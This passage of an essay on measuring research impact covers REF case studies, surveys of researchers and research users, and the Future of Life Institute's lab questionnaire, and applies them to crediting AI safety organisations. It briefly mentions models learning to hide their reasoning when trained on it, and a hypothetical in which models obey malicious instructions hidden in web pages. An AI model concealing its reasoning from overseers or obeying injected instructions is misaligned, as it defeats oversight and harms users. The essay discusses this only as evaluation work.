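In 2014 each case study was four pages long and followed a fixed order. According to Greenhalgh and colleagues, the university first described research from 1993 to 2013, then its effects between 2008 and 2013, with supporting evidence. Panels of academics and research users, such as policymakers and people from industry, read and scored the cases.

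The next round, due to finish in 2029, keeps most of this. Guidance from REF 2029 (2025), the body running that round, replaces the page limit with a limit of 2,200 words. A university may list up to six pieces of research and up to ten outside sources that could corroborate its claims. Panels judge the "reach and significance" of the impact, roughly how widely it spread and how much it mattered.

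The guidance also sets a counterfactual test. Research must have made a "distinct and material contribution", so that without it the impact "would not have occurred or would have been significantly reduced". If the panel decides the research falls short, it does not classify the case.

Asking whether a lab would have made a change without the research is a stricter test than asking whether the research was one of the causes. If two groups publish papers reporting the same flaw, and either paper would have been enough to get it fixed, both groups fail the stricter test when it is read literally. If the lab needed both papers, both groups pass, and the case study rules let each group submit the whole fix as its own impact.

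Panels are also poorly placed to apply the test, because they see little besides the university's narrative. Under the 2029 guidance, they are to judge a case on the information it contains. The outside sources are reserved for audits, which will cover only a proportion of cases. Assessors from the 2014 exercise, quoted in Wonkhe's *REF impact a new mode of scholarly distinction*, recalled similar instructions to leave the corroborating evidence alone unless they saw a problem, and one said that they "ignored it".

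The three imagined cases show how an impact case study could mislead. In case A, the outside group could truthfully write that a lab fixed a flaw after reading the group's paper, but neither the group nor the panel would know about the test the lab had already scheduled. In case B, the group could list the system card as an outside source, and an auditor who checked would find the citation there. Only an interview with the lab's leaders would reveal that the decision came first.

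In case C, the researchers wouldn't know they had anything to claim. If somebody at the lab told them, the claim could go into a confidential case study, which the REF accepts if the organisation concerned agrees. Panel members sign confidentiality agreements, and the REF team destroys unpublished cases after the assessment. A funder of AI safety research could copy this arrangement, since a lab might be willing to confirm the research's influence privately even if it would never publish that information.

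### What universities claimed in 2014

Universities submitted nearly 7,000 case studies in 2014, and the public can read 6,679 of them. Hinrichs and Grant analysed the public ones with text-mining software and, according to Greenhalgh and colleagues, identified 60 kinds of impact and 3,709 pathways from research to impact, more than one for every two cases. They complained that the information was "neither consistent nor standardised", and the universities' attempts to put a monetary value on health gains looked crude and speculative. Software could count the countries or subjects mentioned, but it was unlikely to be able to rank cases that measured different things in different ways.

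Greenhalgh and Fahy (2015), in *Research impact in the community-based health sciences*, read all 162 cases from the panel for public health, health services research and primary care. Most cases claimed several effects.

| Claimed effect of the research | Cases | Share of the 162 |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced a clinical guideline | 122 | 75% |
| Influenced a policy | 88 | 54% |
| Changed clinical or public health practice | 84 | 52% |
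| Reduced illness | 44 | 27% |
| Reduced deaths | 25 | 15% |
| Improved quality of life | 5 | 3% |

A changed guideline is a surrogate outcome, an easily verified stand-in for the benefit people care about. Few of the case studies documented whether doctors were following the guideline. Researchers also often sat on the groups that wrote the guidelines. This gave them a real chance to influence the advice, but it also means that the person claiming the impact may have helped write the evidence for it. The same could happen at an AI lab if an outside researcher helped draft its frontier safety policy and then cited the policy as evidence of impact.

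Some cases had much better evidence. For example, the University of Dundee described a trial of treatments for Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness of the face. A public programme had commissioned the trial as a clinical priority, the result was clear, and existing data systems could detect its effects.

Universities presented the main route from research to impact as direct in 161 of the 162 cases. Weiss and later scholars found that direct use of research is uncommon, so either this branch of health research is unusual or universities left out their less direct successes. Greenhalgh and Fahy suspect that the format encouraged universities to leave them out, since they had to describe the research first and then its measurable effects. They also acknowledge that they could only study submitted cases.

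The exception came from Leeds Beckett University, whose researchers had worked with local organisations and the public on training lay people to promote health. The university's overall impact submission did not score well. This result is only a hint of bias against such work, because the REF did not publish scores for individual cases and this one may have had weaker evidence.

### Choosing the best examples

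Under REF rules, universities choose their strongest examples, which need not represent the rest of their research. A department with 20 to 39 staff will submit three cases in 2029. Suppose two such departments have each completed 100 projects. Half of the first department's projects changed something outside academia, while each of the second's had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so. The second department still has an 88 per cent chance of at least three successes, so both can probably submit three true and impressive cases. A reader who checked every claim would learn almost nothing about which department's research was more likely to have an effect.

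*Does health intervention research have real world policy and practice impacts* (Cohen, Schroeder and colleagues, 2015) started with 721 grants from 2003 to 2007 that Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council identified as possibly funding tests of an intervention, such as a programme to prevent falls. The team found 70 eligible studies, and the lead investigators of 50 completed two surveys and an interview. The team then searched the web for documents to corroborate what the investigators had said.

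They found effects for 19 of the 50 studies and none for the other 31. Twelve people with experience of intervention research, including four current or former health policymakers, then scored the 19. They gave each study separate scores from 1 to 9 for how well the evidence corroborated the claim, how clear the link was between the research and the change, how far the change reached, and how important it was.

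The headline figure of 38 per cent depends on a lenient standard. Two of the 19 studies had led only to things like training courses, manuals or endorsed guidance, which the team considered the lowest level of impact. Only eight studies averaged at least 6 on both of the first two questions, where a score of 6 meant that a claim was "probably corroborated" and that the research had made a "good contribution".

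| Standard | Studies | Share of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Any effect, including training materials | 19 | 38% |
| A change in policy or practice | 17 | 34% |
| Average score of 6 or more for both corroboration and attribution | 8 | 16% |

A university that had run all 50 studies could have filled a REF submission with the best eight, and readers would not have heard about the other 42.

The Australian figures are also uncertain. The overall share of studies with an effect would be 27 per cent if none of the 20 studies whose investigators dropped out had one, and 56 per cent if all of them did. Nearly half of the 50 studies had finished within three years of the data collection, so some effects may have come later. Investigators may also not have known who was using their work. The panel members agreed closely about the strongest cases but much less about the weak ones, for which they had little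 evidence. Some also scored modest changes 8 for importance, although the scoring guide reserved a 9 for something like the human papillomavirus vaccine, which prevents cervical cancer.

The definition of impact affects results as much as sampling does. *Increased use of knowledge translation strategies is associated with greater research impact* (Wolfenden, Mooney and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of public health trial authors, with responses for 104 of 208 eligible trials. The respondents reported at least one impact for 65 per cent of those 104 trials, whereas Cohen and colleagues had found effects for only three of their 18 prevention and health promotion studies. But Wolfenden and colleagues counted a citation in a policy document as an impact, and that was the most common kind reported.

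They also checked a random sample of 20 trials. They verified at least one impact for 15 of them, but found no documents to support five of the impacts that researchers had reported. This suggests that most researchers who claim an impact can point to something real, at least when a citation is enough.

The survey found a significant association between reported impact and the authors' efforts to get their research used, such as training staff or writing summaries for practitioners. Each extra point on an eight-point scale of effort was associated with roughly 30 per cent higher odds of a reported impact. The survey found no significant association between reported impact and whether the intervention had worked, but it could easily have missed a real one because only 11 of the trials lacked any evidence that the intervention worked. Still, anyone who rewards reported impact may be partly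 rewarding promotion of the research.

### Hindsight and missing rivals

People who write case studies already know the outcome. If a ministry adopted a programme in 2012, a meeting with officials in 2009 looks like the start of the adoption. The same meeting would probably not appear in any account if the ministry had rejected the programme. *A narrative review of research impact assessment models and methods* (Milat, Bauman and Redman, 2015) warns that case studies designed after the event are particularly open to biased reporting.

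People who used the research can correct some of this, but evaluators seldom ask them. Of the 32 publications in that review, only four reported interviews with users from outside academia. Most relied on lead investigators, peer review or both, which the reviewers said left room for "gilding the lily". Milat, Laws and colleagues were more thorough in *Policy and practice impacts of applied research* (2013). They studied all 15 projects funded by one Australian grant scheme and interviewed 29 users as well as 17 investigators.

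Users are especially helpful in identifying rival explanations. The REF asks a university to acknowledge other research that made a key contribution, but a ministry may have acted because of an election, a budget cut or a scandal. The university has little reason to investigate these, and a panel that reads only the narrative may not think of them. Process tracing requires this information because it tests a causal account against its rivals.

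### When money depends on the score

Impact counted for 20 per cent of a university's total score in 2014 and 25 per cent in 2021. The final guidance for the next round, which REF 2029 (2025) updated in November 2026, keeps it at 25 per cent (AcademicJobs, *REF 2029 Update*). Public funders use the results to help distribute about £2 billion a year. If funding followed the weights, about £500 million a year would depend on case studies. That would be roughly £70,000 a year for each case study if universities submitted as many as in 2014.

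Universities spend heavily on writing case studies because funding depends on them. Times Higher Education's *REF 2014* put the cost of the impact element at £55 million. A case study cost a median of £7,500 and took about 30 days, compared with five days in a pilot where no funding was at stake. Many universities admitted rewriting cases more than ten times. Catriona Manville, who led an evaluation of the exercise, thought much of this time was "gold plating", though some of it may have gone into finding better evidence.

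The number of case studies a department must submit depends on its staff numbers. Anthony Kelly, who sat on the education panel, said in *Higher Education Reform* that some departments had entered fewer staff to avoid having to find another case study. He was defending the REF at the time. The 2029 round will use average staff numbers from universities' regular records, which should make it harder to leave staff out.

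The effect on what people choose to study is harder to measure. Trisha Greenhalgh, who has both studied impact and assessed it for the REF, argued in *We must do more to tell the full story of impact* (Times Higher Education) that the exercise was missing "large swathes of impact". If so, a department that wants money has a reason to prefer a trial that could change a guideline next year over work that might slowly change how officials think. Neither her reading of the 162 cases nor the text-mining study can show that departments responded this way, because both looked at what universities submitted, not what they had stopped doing.

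Impact case studies may also disadvantage research that is unwelcome to its users. A university needs outside sources to support its claims of impact, and an organisation embarrassed by a study is unlikely to write a helpful letter. Researchers who depend on such letters have a reason to stay on good terms with the people they study. This would matter a great deal in AI safety, where some of the most valuable findings are about a lab's own failures.

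Defenders of the REF have reasonable replies on fairness. *Assessing impact submissions for REF2014* (Manville, Guthrie and colleagues, 2015) evaluated the process for the UK's higher education bodies. RAND Europe's *It Worked* (2015), which announced the results, reported that assessors found the process fair, but it also warned about the risk of unsubstantiated and false claims. Kelly described frequent and thorough checks on scoring within and between panels. Assessors in Watermeyer's *SRHE Research Award Report* (2020) likewise said that calibrating their scores had given them confidence, although some felt under surveillance by the senior panels.

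This evidence is about how the process felt to the people who ran it. Assessors can agree and still be wrong about what happened inside a ministry. To measure accuracy, somebody would have to independently investigate a random sample of cases and compare the findings with the scores. The cases are also hard to compare by score, because most received 3, 3.5 or 4 points out of 4.

Defenders can respond to the charge of narrowness by pointing out that the rules do not exclude diffuse influence. NCCPE's *Research Excellence Framework (REF)*, a guide from a centre that promotes public engagement, reports that around half of past case studies featured such engagement, despite fears that panels would mark it down. The 2029 guidance explicitly accepts indirect and non-linear influence and encourages universities to describe how they worked with users. It also no longer requires the underlying research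 to meet a minimum quality. This change makes room for useful local studies, but it also allows a university to earn credit for persuading people with weak research.

Selecting successes is also defensible for some purposes. If a few projects produce most of the benefit, as one might expect with new medicines, the best cases may account for much of a university's total impact. A government can reward great successes without knowing the failure rate, but a donor choosing between two safety organisations needs to know it, because the donor pays for the failures too.

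Machine assessment might reduce the cost, but it would not fix these problems. *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the final rules for 2029 allow AI only for internal administration and leave people to judge quality. A scoring program would be hard to test on the 2014 cases, because scores for individual cases were not published and a developer could compare the program only with results for whole submissions. Even a program that matched the panels perfectly would share their main weakness, because it would read the same narrative written by the claimant and could not detect the scheduled test in case A.

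### The claims of AI safety organisations

Safety organisations that depend on donors have much the same incentive as universities to present their best results, and no panel scores what they publish. The REF's questions still make a useful checklist.

METR's work on frontier safety policies would make an attractive case study. METR introduced the idea and later counted twelve companies with such a policy. A REF panel would want more evidence than those two facts to conclude that METR changed how the twelve companies govern their models, though a donor could easily read the facts together as a claim that it did.

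| Question | What the two facts establish | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What was the research? | METR proposed a kind of policy | The findings or methods behind the proposal, since the REF requires research and not just a good idea |
| What changed? | Twelve companies published policies | A training or deployment decision that came out differently because of a policy |
| How did the research lead to the change? | The proposal was public | An account from the people who wrote each company's policy |
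| Would it have happened anyway? | Nothing | What each company would have published without METR |
| Who else contributed? | Nothing | The part played by legislators, rival companies and the labs' own staff |

A published policy, like a changed guideline, is a surrogate outcome. A company whose policy states conditions for halting development may never halt. The count also mixes companies with different reasons for writing a policy. METR's count would include a company that wrote one only to comply with California's law, though that company might not belong in METR's case study. If legislators had taken the idea from METR, however, the REF would accept that as indirect influence.

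A hypothetical example shows how much the counterfactual question could matter. Suppose that without METR's proposal, four of the twelve companies would have published the same policy on the same date, five would have published it a year later, and three never would have. METR would then deserve credit for three policies and for bringing five others forward by a year. That would be a large effect for a small organisation, but much smaller than being responsible for all twelve policies.

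Apollo Research could make the more recent claim that its argument for putting evaluators inside labs helped bring about the pilots OpenAI announced in November 2026. The announcement would strongly corroborate that Apollo's pilot exists, but it would not establish why OpenAI agreed to it. GovAI had made a similar case, and Sam Altman had already promised evaluators closer access. A panel would need someone at OpenAI to explain which of these influenced the decision, and whether the company had already planned the pilots.

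The panel would also give Apollo no credit yet for anything its evaluators might discover during their four months at the company, because the REF counts only effects that have already occurred. Donors often have to decide before any effects occur, but they can ask an organisation to report the access it gained separately from any changes the lab made to its safeguards.

Letters confirming that research changed an organization's practice need more caution when they come from AI labs than when they come from hospitals. A lab benefits from looking responsive to safety research, so it may credit an outside group for a change it had already planned. It may also refuse to confirm a change if doing so would reveal an earlier mistake. A lab's praise could therefore be weaker evidence than a dated internal message that an auditor has seen in confidence.

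Donors could get a better answer by copying the Australian design. They would list every project an organisation finished in a given year, including those it no longer mentions, and ask the same questions about each. To keep the work manageable, Cohen and colleagues suggest that evaluators leave a claim unscored until there is adequate evidence for it, and interview users only after a panel has picked out the claims that might matter. If a safety organisation had 30 finished projects and six plausible claims, evaluators would need to find people at the labs who could speak about only six decisions, but they would still count all 30 projects when calculating the share that had an impact.

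## Surveys of researchers and of the people who decide

To find out whether research changed a decision, an evaluator can ask the researchers or the people who decided. Researchers can list all their projects, including the failures, but often don't know what anyone did with the results. Decision-makers know more about their own choices, but they may not remember where an idea came from and can't comment on papers that never reached them.

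A survey of researchers estimates the share of projects that had an effect, whereas a survey of users estimates the share of users who found something useful. Evaluators of Belgium's Health Care Knowledge Centre, which advises the government on treatments, ran both kinds. They found that 58 per cent of project coordinators thought their project had contributed to policy, and 16 of 20 outside stakeholders said the centre's findings had influenced decisions. These results are compatible, because a stakeholder who had used a single report could say yes even if most other reports had gone unread.

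### What researchers report

Hanney and colleagues reviewed 36 evaluations of health research programmes. Of these, 21 included a survey of the researchers, usually only the lead investigator of each project.

Hong Kong's Health and Health Services Research Fund surveyed the investigators of 205 projects. Of the 178 who replied, 35 per cent reported an effect on policy, 42 per cent a benefit to health services and 49 per cent a change in what doctors or other staff did. Greenhalgh and colleagues point out that the survey relied entirely on researchers' own accounts. Australia's National Breast Cancer Foundation got replies from 153 of 242 researchers, and 10 per cent reported a change in policy. In North Thames, then a region of England's National Health Service, 115 of 164 investigators replied to a survey, and 41 per cent reported an influence on policy.

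These percentages leave out everyone who did not reply. Suppose a fraction *r* of the researchers reply and a fraction *p* of those report an effect. If every answer is correct, the share of all projects with an effect must lie between

*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*)

In North Thames, about 47 of the 115 projects with replies (41 per cent) influenced policy. The true share was 29 per cent (47 of 164) if none of the 49 projects without replies influenced policy, and 59 per cent (96 of 164) if all of them did. The gap between the lowest and highest possible shares always equals the share of people who did not reply.

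| Survey | Replied | Reported an effect on policy | Possible share of all projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 178 of 205 | 35% | 30–44% |
| North Thames | 115 of 164 | 41% | 29–59% |
| Australian breast cancer research | 153 of 242 | 10% | 6–43% |

The table assumes that the percentages are shares of those who replied. Non-response alone is very unlikely to explain the whole difference between the surveys. It is possible, because all three ranges include 40 per cent, but about 82 of the 89 Australians who did not reply would need to have changed policy. The difference between Hong Kong and North Thames, however, could easily be due to who replied.

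People who reply to a survey are probably not typical of everyone who was asked. *An assessment of the impact of the NHS Health Technology Assessment Programme* (Hanney, Buxton and colleagues, 2007) describes a survey of the North Thames research programme in Britain, in which researchers whose proposals had been rated highest were more likely to reply. If the projects with no reply were half as likely as the others to have influenced policy, the share of all projects that did so would fall from 41 to about 35 per cent.

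### Checking the answers against case studies

The North Thames evaluators tested their questionnaire by studying 19 of the projects in more detail (18, according to one of their papers). They used the questionnaire answers to score each project's benefits, then scored them again after interviewing the researchers and some of the people who might have used the results. The scores reflected how important the research had been to a change and how high up the health service the change had happened.

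The second score often differed somewhat from the first, but not consistently in either direction, and researchers had not generally exaggerated the benefits greatly. Hanney, Davies and Buxton (1999), in *Assessing benefits from health research projects*, concluded that questionnaires were "reasonably robust" for routine monitoring. Later evaluations of the Health Technology Assessment programme and of Asthma UK's research made similar comparisons and also found little exaggeration.

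This is reassuring only up to a point, because the case studies drew heavily on interviews with the same researchers who had filled in the forms. A researcher who wrongly believes that her trial persuaded a ministry will probably say so both on the form and in the interview. Stephen Hanney also worked on all three evaluations, and he and Martin Buxton had devised the framework behind the questionnaires. They acknowledged in 2007 that people could see this as a conflict of interest. Searching for documents, as Cohen and colleagues did for 50 Australian health studies, would be a more independent check.

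Errors that cancel out in a survey's total can still matter for individual projects. Suppose 40 of 100 projects influenced policy, and the researchers miss ten of those and wrongly claim ten others. The total is still correct at 40 per cent, but a quarter of the projects counted as influential had no effect on policy. The survey is accurate enough for a government deciding whether its research programme as a whole is worthwhile, but not for a donor deciding which group to fund again.

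Nor will the errors necessarily cancel. Let *s* be the share of real effects that researchers report, and *f* the share of projects without an effect for which they claim one anyway. If researchers report effects for a share *p* of projects, the true share is

π = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the North Thames researchers reported 70 per cent of real effects and wrongly claimed effects for 10 per cent of the projects that had none, their figure of 41 per cent implies that 52 per cent of projects had real effects. If they reported 90 per cent of real effects but wrongly claimed effects for 25 per cent of the other projects, the true share was 25 per cent. Both estimates cover only the people who replied, so this uncertainty adds to the bounds above.

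To estimate *s* and *f*, an evaluator has to investigate some researchers who answered no as well as some who answered yes. *Assessing the Payback from Health R&D* (Buxton, Croxson and Hanney, 1999) proposed a system that would allow this. Every lead researcher would fill in a questionnaire, perhaps once a year, and evaluators would check a sample of the answers through user surveys, case studies and the sources cited in policy documents.

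Suppose 100 safety researchers reply and 40 say that a lab used their work to make a decision. An auditor checks ten of the 40 and confirms eight, then checks ten of the other 60 and finds one effect that the researcher hadn't known about. The estimated share of researchers whose work affected a lab's decision is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38 per cent. With so few checks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 23 to 53 per cent. In this design, only the checks on negative answers could detect case C, in which a lab dropped a training plan because of a paper whose authors never found out.

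### Hopes, wording and credit

Hanney, Buxton and their co-authors warned that investigators may report an effect where they only hope for one. The Australian breast cancer survey therefore asked about the two separately. It found that 10 per cent of researchers said their work had changed policy and 29 per cent expected it to. For clinical practice the figures were 14 and 39 per cent. Many of the projects had only recently finished, so some of those expectations may have been reasonable. But a single question about "policy impact" would have mixed the two and could have given a figure two or three times too high.

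Survey answers can depend as much on how a question is worded as on the facts. At a women's and children's hospital in Halifax, Canada, 32 per cent of the researchers who replied said that their projects had resulted in a change in clinical practice, while 55 per cent said that their research had informed practice by giving staff a broader understanding. The lower figure is closer to instrumental use and the higher one to conceptual use. The review of 36 evaluations averaged the two to compare the hospital with other programmes, so the 43 per cent it reports does not correspond to either question.

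An impact on policy can be defined broadly. An American evaluation of research on physical activity counted testifying to policymakers, or simply meeting them, as an impact, and researchers could also include the influence of their whole field. In the survey, 25 per cent reported an impact, and in interviews, where the questions were slightly different, 43 per cent did. By that definition, an AI safety researcher who had given a talk at a lab could truthfully claim an impact.

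Researchers also have reasons to claim credit, especially when the organisation surveying them decides on their next grant. Hanney and Buxton's 2007 report lists possible conflicts of interest for each study it reviewed, and the funder of the original research had often paid for the evaluation. Some researchers instead understate their influence because nobody told them what happened to their work.

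If researchers don't know what effects their work had, or exaggerate them, a survey can produce misleading advice about how to have an impact. In the Hong Kong survey, investigators who had kept in touch with potential users, or had joined policy committees as a result of their research, reported more effects. Contact with users may well help, but a researcher who sits on a committee is also more likely to hear that it used her work, and people who overstate their effects may also overstate their contact. The survey can't separate these explanations because each investigator reported both the contact and the effects.

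### What users say they used

Asking the people who use research avoids most of these problems and is one of the few ways to detect conceptual use, which seldom leaves a citation. Amara, Ouimet and Landry's large 2004 survey of how government agencies used university research distinguished the three kinds of use, and Greenhalgh and colleagues cite it as their evidence for ranking instrumental use last.

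The figure for symbolic use probably needs the most caution. Few officials like to say that they used a study to defend a decision they had already made. Some will misremember a report they read in March as a reason for what they did in January. That error would make case B, where an employee cited a paper two months after the decision, look like instrumental use. Asking when somebody first saw a paper is safer than asking whether it influenced them.

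Users may also say what they think the person asking wants to hear. Dixon and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2003 study of reports on new treatments written by a committee in the health service's South and West region. According to Hanney and colleagues, Dixon's team asked clinicians and managers about seven sources of guidance without revealing which one it was studying, and also compared the region with others.

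Clinicians and managers in the South and West made considerable use of the committee's reports, but people elsewhere did not. Local respondents said the quality of the information was their main reason for using them. The reports were just as good in the other regions, so something local, perhaps knowing the people on the committee, must have mattered more than the respondents realised or admitted. The study also compared routine data on treatment use before and after four of the reports, and could not identify an effect on practice.

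People can therefore report what they used more reliably than why they used it. Staff at an AI lab would probably also say that they choose papers for their quality, even if they mostly read work by former colleagues.

It is also hard to get users to reply, because they gain little by answering. When evaluators studied a British programme of research on how to get findings into practice, 83 per cent of the lead researchers returned the questionnaire, but an electronic survey of users got a poor response. Evaluators of a British programme of social research on AIDS recommended telephone interviews, because an interviewer can explain what the questions mean. They interviewed the researchers first, then the users the researchers named, and asked those users to suggest others. This works well when the researcher knows at least one user. In case C she knows none, so an evaluator would have to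 start inside the lab.

### Surveys of firms

Economists have surveyed companies about academic research since well before there were AI labs, and two of their questions would be worth copying.

For *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation* (1991), Edwin Mansfield asked 76 large American firms in seven industries how much the new products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985 depended on recent academic research. The firms estimated that, without this research, about 11 per cent of the products and 9 per cent of the processes would have been substantially delayed or never developed. They had developed another 8 per cent of the products with very substantial help from it.

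The 11 per cent estimates the counterfactual difference, and the 8 per cent is closer to a measure of contribution. Mansfield also started from all of a firm's new products, so the firms could not report only those that owed something to a university. The weakness is that executives had to guess what would have happened without the academic research. They may not have known that a rival group was about to publish the same result, or that their own engineers had nearly solved the problem.

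An evaluator could similarly ask a lab which of the safeguards it introduced last year it would have introduced at least a month later, or never, without outside research. The answer depends on the threshold. In case A, the paper brought a fix forward by two months, so it would count under a one-month threshold but not a three-month one. The evaluator would do better to ask how much later, if ever, the lab would have introduced each safeguard.

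*Links and Impacts* (2002), by Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh, examined how research reaches companies. It used the 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey of industrial research managers, which Roach and Cohen later compared with patents. Managers rated how important each of ten channels had been to a major project their unit had recently completed. About 41 per cent rated publications and reports at least moderately important, compared with about 36 per cent for informal contact, 35 per cent for meetings and conferences, 32 per cent for consulting, 18 per cent for patents and 10 per cent for licences.

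Asking about one recent project probably produced more accurate answers than a general question about "the value of academic research" would have. The channels overlap, since a manager may hear about a paper at a conference and then call its author. Even so, the high ratings for conversation and consulting suggest that an evaluator who asks lab staff only about papers will miss a lot of research's influence.

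### Questionnaires sent to AI labs

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It bases the grades on public documents and a questionnaire of 34 questions. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblower protection, six about outside testing before release, three about the use of models inside the company, and nine about safety practices, teams and policies.

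None of the questions asks which research a company used to make a decision. The section on outside testing covers who tested the model, how much access they had and for how long, and whether they could publish, but not whether their findings changed the release.

One question, which comes close to case C, was whether companies agree that developers should be cautious about training a model on its own written reasoning, because this may teach the model to hide what it is doing. OpenAI agreed, and cited a paper of its own and a joint paper with others. It added that it had found and fixed some accidental grading of written reasoning in the training of released models. This answer is good evidence that OpenAI takes the finding seriously, but poor evidence that either paper changed the company's mind, since OpenAI helped to write both.

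Five of the nine companies replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. With four companies missing, the upper and lower bounds on the share giving any particular answer are 44 percentage points apart. The missing companies also probably differ from those that replied. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies in July 2025 what safety testing they required before using a model widely inside the company, xAI answered that it had no formal requirements. It did not reply in 2026. If an evaluator averaged each year's replies, xAI's absence would raise the 2026 average even if no company had changed its practices.

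Repeating a question helps to date a change in a company's position, as long as the company keeps answering. In 2025, when asked about internal use, OpenAI said that models at or approaching its Critical level of capability would need extra safeguards during development. In 2026, it said that internal use became a concern once a model reached the lower High level in cybersecurity, and that it was speeding up work on safeguards. The questionnaire had no question about why OpenAI's position had changed. With one follow-up question, OpenAI might have named a paper, an incident or a new law as the reason.

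Companies have good reason to give flattering answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, because the institute passes the replies to the experts who grade the companies and publishes them in full. It also counts completing the survey as one of its indicators. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims. It tells companies not to include confidential information, which is sensible for a public document but excludes most of what an evaluator of research would want to know.

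Even with a factual question, anyone comparing companies' answers has to check which model each company meant. The form covered each company's most capable public model and listed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered about the newer GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### A placebo survey of lab staff

An official reply gives a company's agreed position, so an evaluator who wants to know what research people used would have to ask staff individually. The evaluator could include a placebo, a similar work that the respondent had not cited, as Jaffe and colleagues did in their survey of inventors. To avoid misleading staff about the placebo, the survey could show them a mixed list of papers without saying which ones the lab had cited, much as Dixon and colleagues hid the source they were studying.

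Lab staff may have used a paper without citing it, so an uncited paper is an imperfect placebo. The evaluator therefore needs some papers that nobody at the lab could have used, such as ones by outside authors that first appeared after the decision.

| Paper on the list | What it means if somebody reports using it |
|---|---|
| Cited in the lab's system card | Real use or a false memory |
| On the same topic and from the same year, but not cited | Hidden use or a false memory |
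| First published after the decision | Almost certainly a false memory |

Researchers circulate drafts and give talks before they publish, so the evaluator should choose late papers whose authors confirm that they had shared nothing with the lab.

Each staff member would see a few papers of each type in random order. For each paper, the evaluator would ask whether they had read it, when they first heard of it, and what, if anything, their team did differently because of it. The evaluator could end with an open question about other papers, talks or conversations that had mattered. In case B, the answer about timing would show that the paper arrived after the decision. In case C, the team member could name the paper even if it was not on the list.

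Suppose staff report using 50 per cent of the cited papers they are shown, 20 per cent of the uncited ones and 8 per cent of the late ones. If people always report real use and the same 8 per cent rate of false memories applies to every paper they did not use, the true rate of use is

*u* = (reported rate − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08)

This gives an estimate that the lab used about 46 per cent of the cited papers and 13 per cent of the uncited ones. If the system card cites 40 outside papers and omits 200 relevant ones, the lab used about 18 of the cited papers and 26 of the uncited ones, so the card cites about 41 per cent of the outside papers that the lab used. The correction for citation counts requires these two rates, which an evaluator otherwise has to assume.

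Counting a paper as used whenever any employee claims to have used it would credit many papers that nobody used. If five employees each have an independent 8 per cent chance of wrongly remembering a paper, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one of them will. Asking only one person about each paper, or requiring two people to agree, reduces these errors but can miss papers that only one person read.

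### Confidentiality and loyalty

Lab staff may not be free to answer surveys. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their agreements with employees contain clauses that could deter them from raising safety concerns. One company replied that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosure, but not reports within the company or to regulators. Another said it had no such restrictions. Exceptions for internal and regulatory reports protect someone who reports a danger, but they may not protect someone who says in a survey which paper led a team to abandon a training method, because that is ordinary business information rather than a complaint.

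Outside researchers face similar limits. OpenAI said in its reply to the same questionnaire that results from pre-release testing fall under a non-disclosure agreement or need the company's approval. The researchers with the most direct influence on a release may therefore be the least able to report it, in which case a survey of safety researchers would undercount them.

A coin toss can give employees some protection if they fear that an answer could get them into trouble. Each employee tosses a coin in private, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody else can tell whether a particular yes came from the coin, but the evaluator can still estimate the share of employees for whom yes is the true answer. If 60 per cent say yes, the estimate is 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 20 per cent. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. With 100 employees,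 its standard error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 for a direct question. The method also produces only a percentage, so an evaluator could learn that teams had dropped plans because of research but not which research was responsible.

Anonymity does less to correct for loyalty. An employee who is proud of the company may exaggerate how closely it follows safety research, which inflates the estimate of uptake, or may insist that it would have made the right decision without outside help, which deflates the estimate of the counterfactual difference. Asking about papers published too late to have affected the decision would catch people who claim to have used everything, but not people who distort their answers only in plausible ways. Former employees have different loyalties, and some have grievances, so the evaluator should survey them as well and report their answers separately.

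Evaluators inside a lab could run such a survey under the lab's confidentiality rules and publish only the totals. Staff would not have to share secrets with an outsider, but they might wonder whether their managers would see their answers.

The totals would be useful for a whole company but not for a single decision. In the example, the difference between the cited and uncited papers is 30 percentage points. If 60 employees each judge two papers of each type, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points. If the evaluator surveys only the six people who made one decision, it rises to about 18 points. The evaluator would then learn more by interviewing all six and asking to see their messages.

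## Experiments and before-and-after comparisons

Documents, case studies and surveys can show that a lab used a paper, but they rarely show what the lab would have done without it, because nobody observed that. Evaluators who need to know usually ask people to imagine it, as Mansfield did when he asked executives which products they would have delayed without academic research.

If several labs' models share a flaw and an evaluator tells only some of the labs about it, the others serve as a comparison group. Their behavior suggests what the informed labs would have done without being told. The comparison is less reliable the more the labs differ, or if news of the flaw reaches the comparison group.

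### Three designs

In a randomised experiment, the evaluator randomly chooses who receives a piece of research and later compares recipients with non-recipients. Before the experiment, the two groups differ only by chance, and a statistician can calculate how big a difference chance is likely to produce.

An interrupted time series needs no second group. The evaluator measures one outcome at regular intervals before and after an event and fits a line to each part:

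*y* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *d*(*t* − *T*)*D*

Here *t* is time, *T* is the date of the event, and *D* is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. *c* is the size of any sudden jump at the event, and *d* is any change in slope. The counterfactual is the old line, *a* + *bt*, extended past the event. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* used the level and trend of fentanyl prescriptions before a new safety programme to predict what would have happened without it.

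Both the immediate change and the change in trend matter. In June 2013, English guidelines recommended tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, for preventing the disease as well as treating it. According to *Impact of NICE guidance on tamoxifen prescribing in England 2011–2017*, prescriptions did not jump, but after being nearly flat at about 137 daily doses a month per 1,000 women, they began to rise by about 0.4 doses each month. The rise was so gradual that an evaluator who stopped after two months would have concluded that the guidelines had no effect. By December 2016, prescriptions were roughly 10 per cent above the level predicted by the earlier trend.

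Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose researchers tell two labs that their models obey malicious instructions hidden in web pages, but don't tell two other labs. They test all four labs' models before the disclosure and three months after it.

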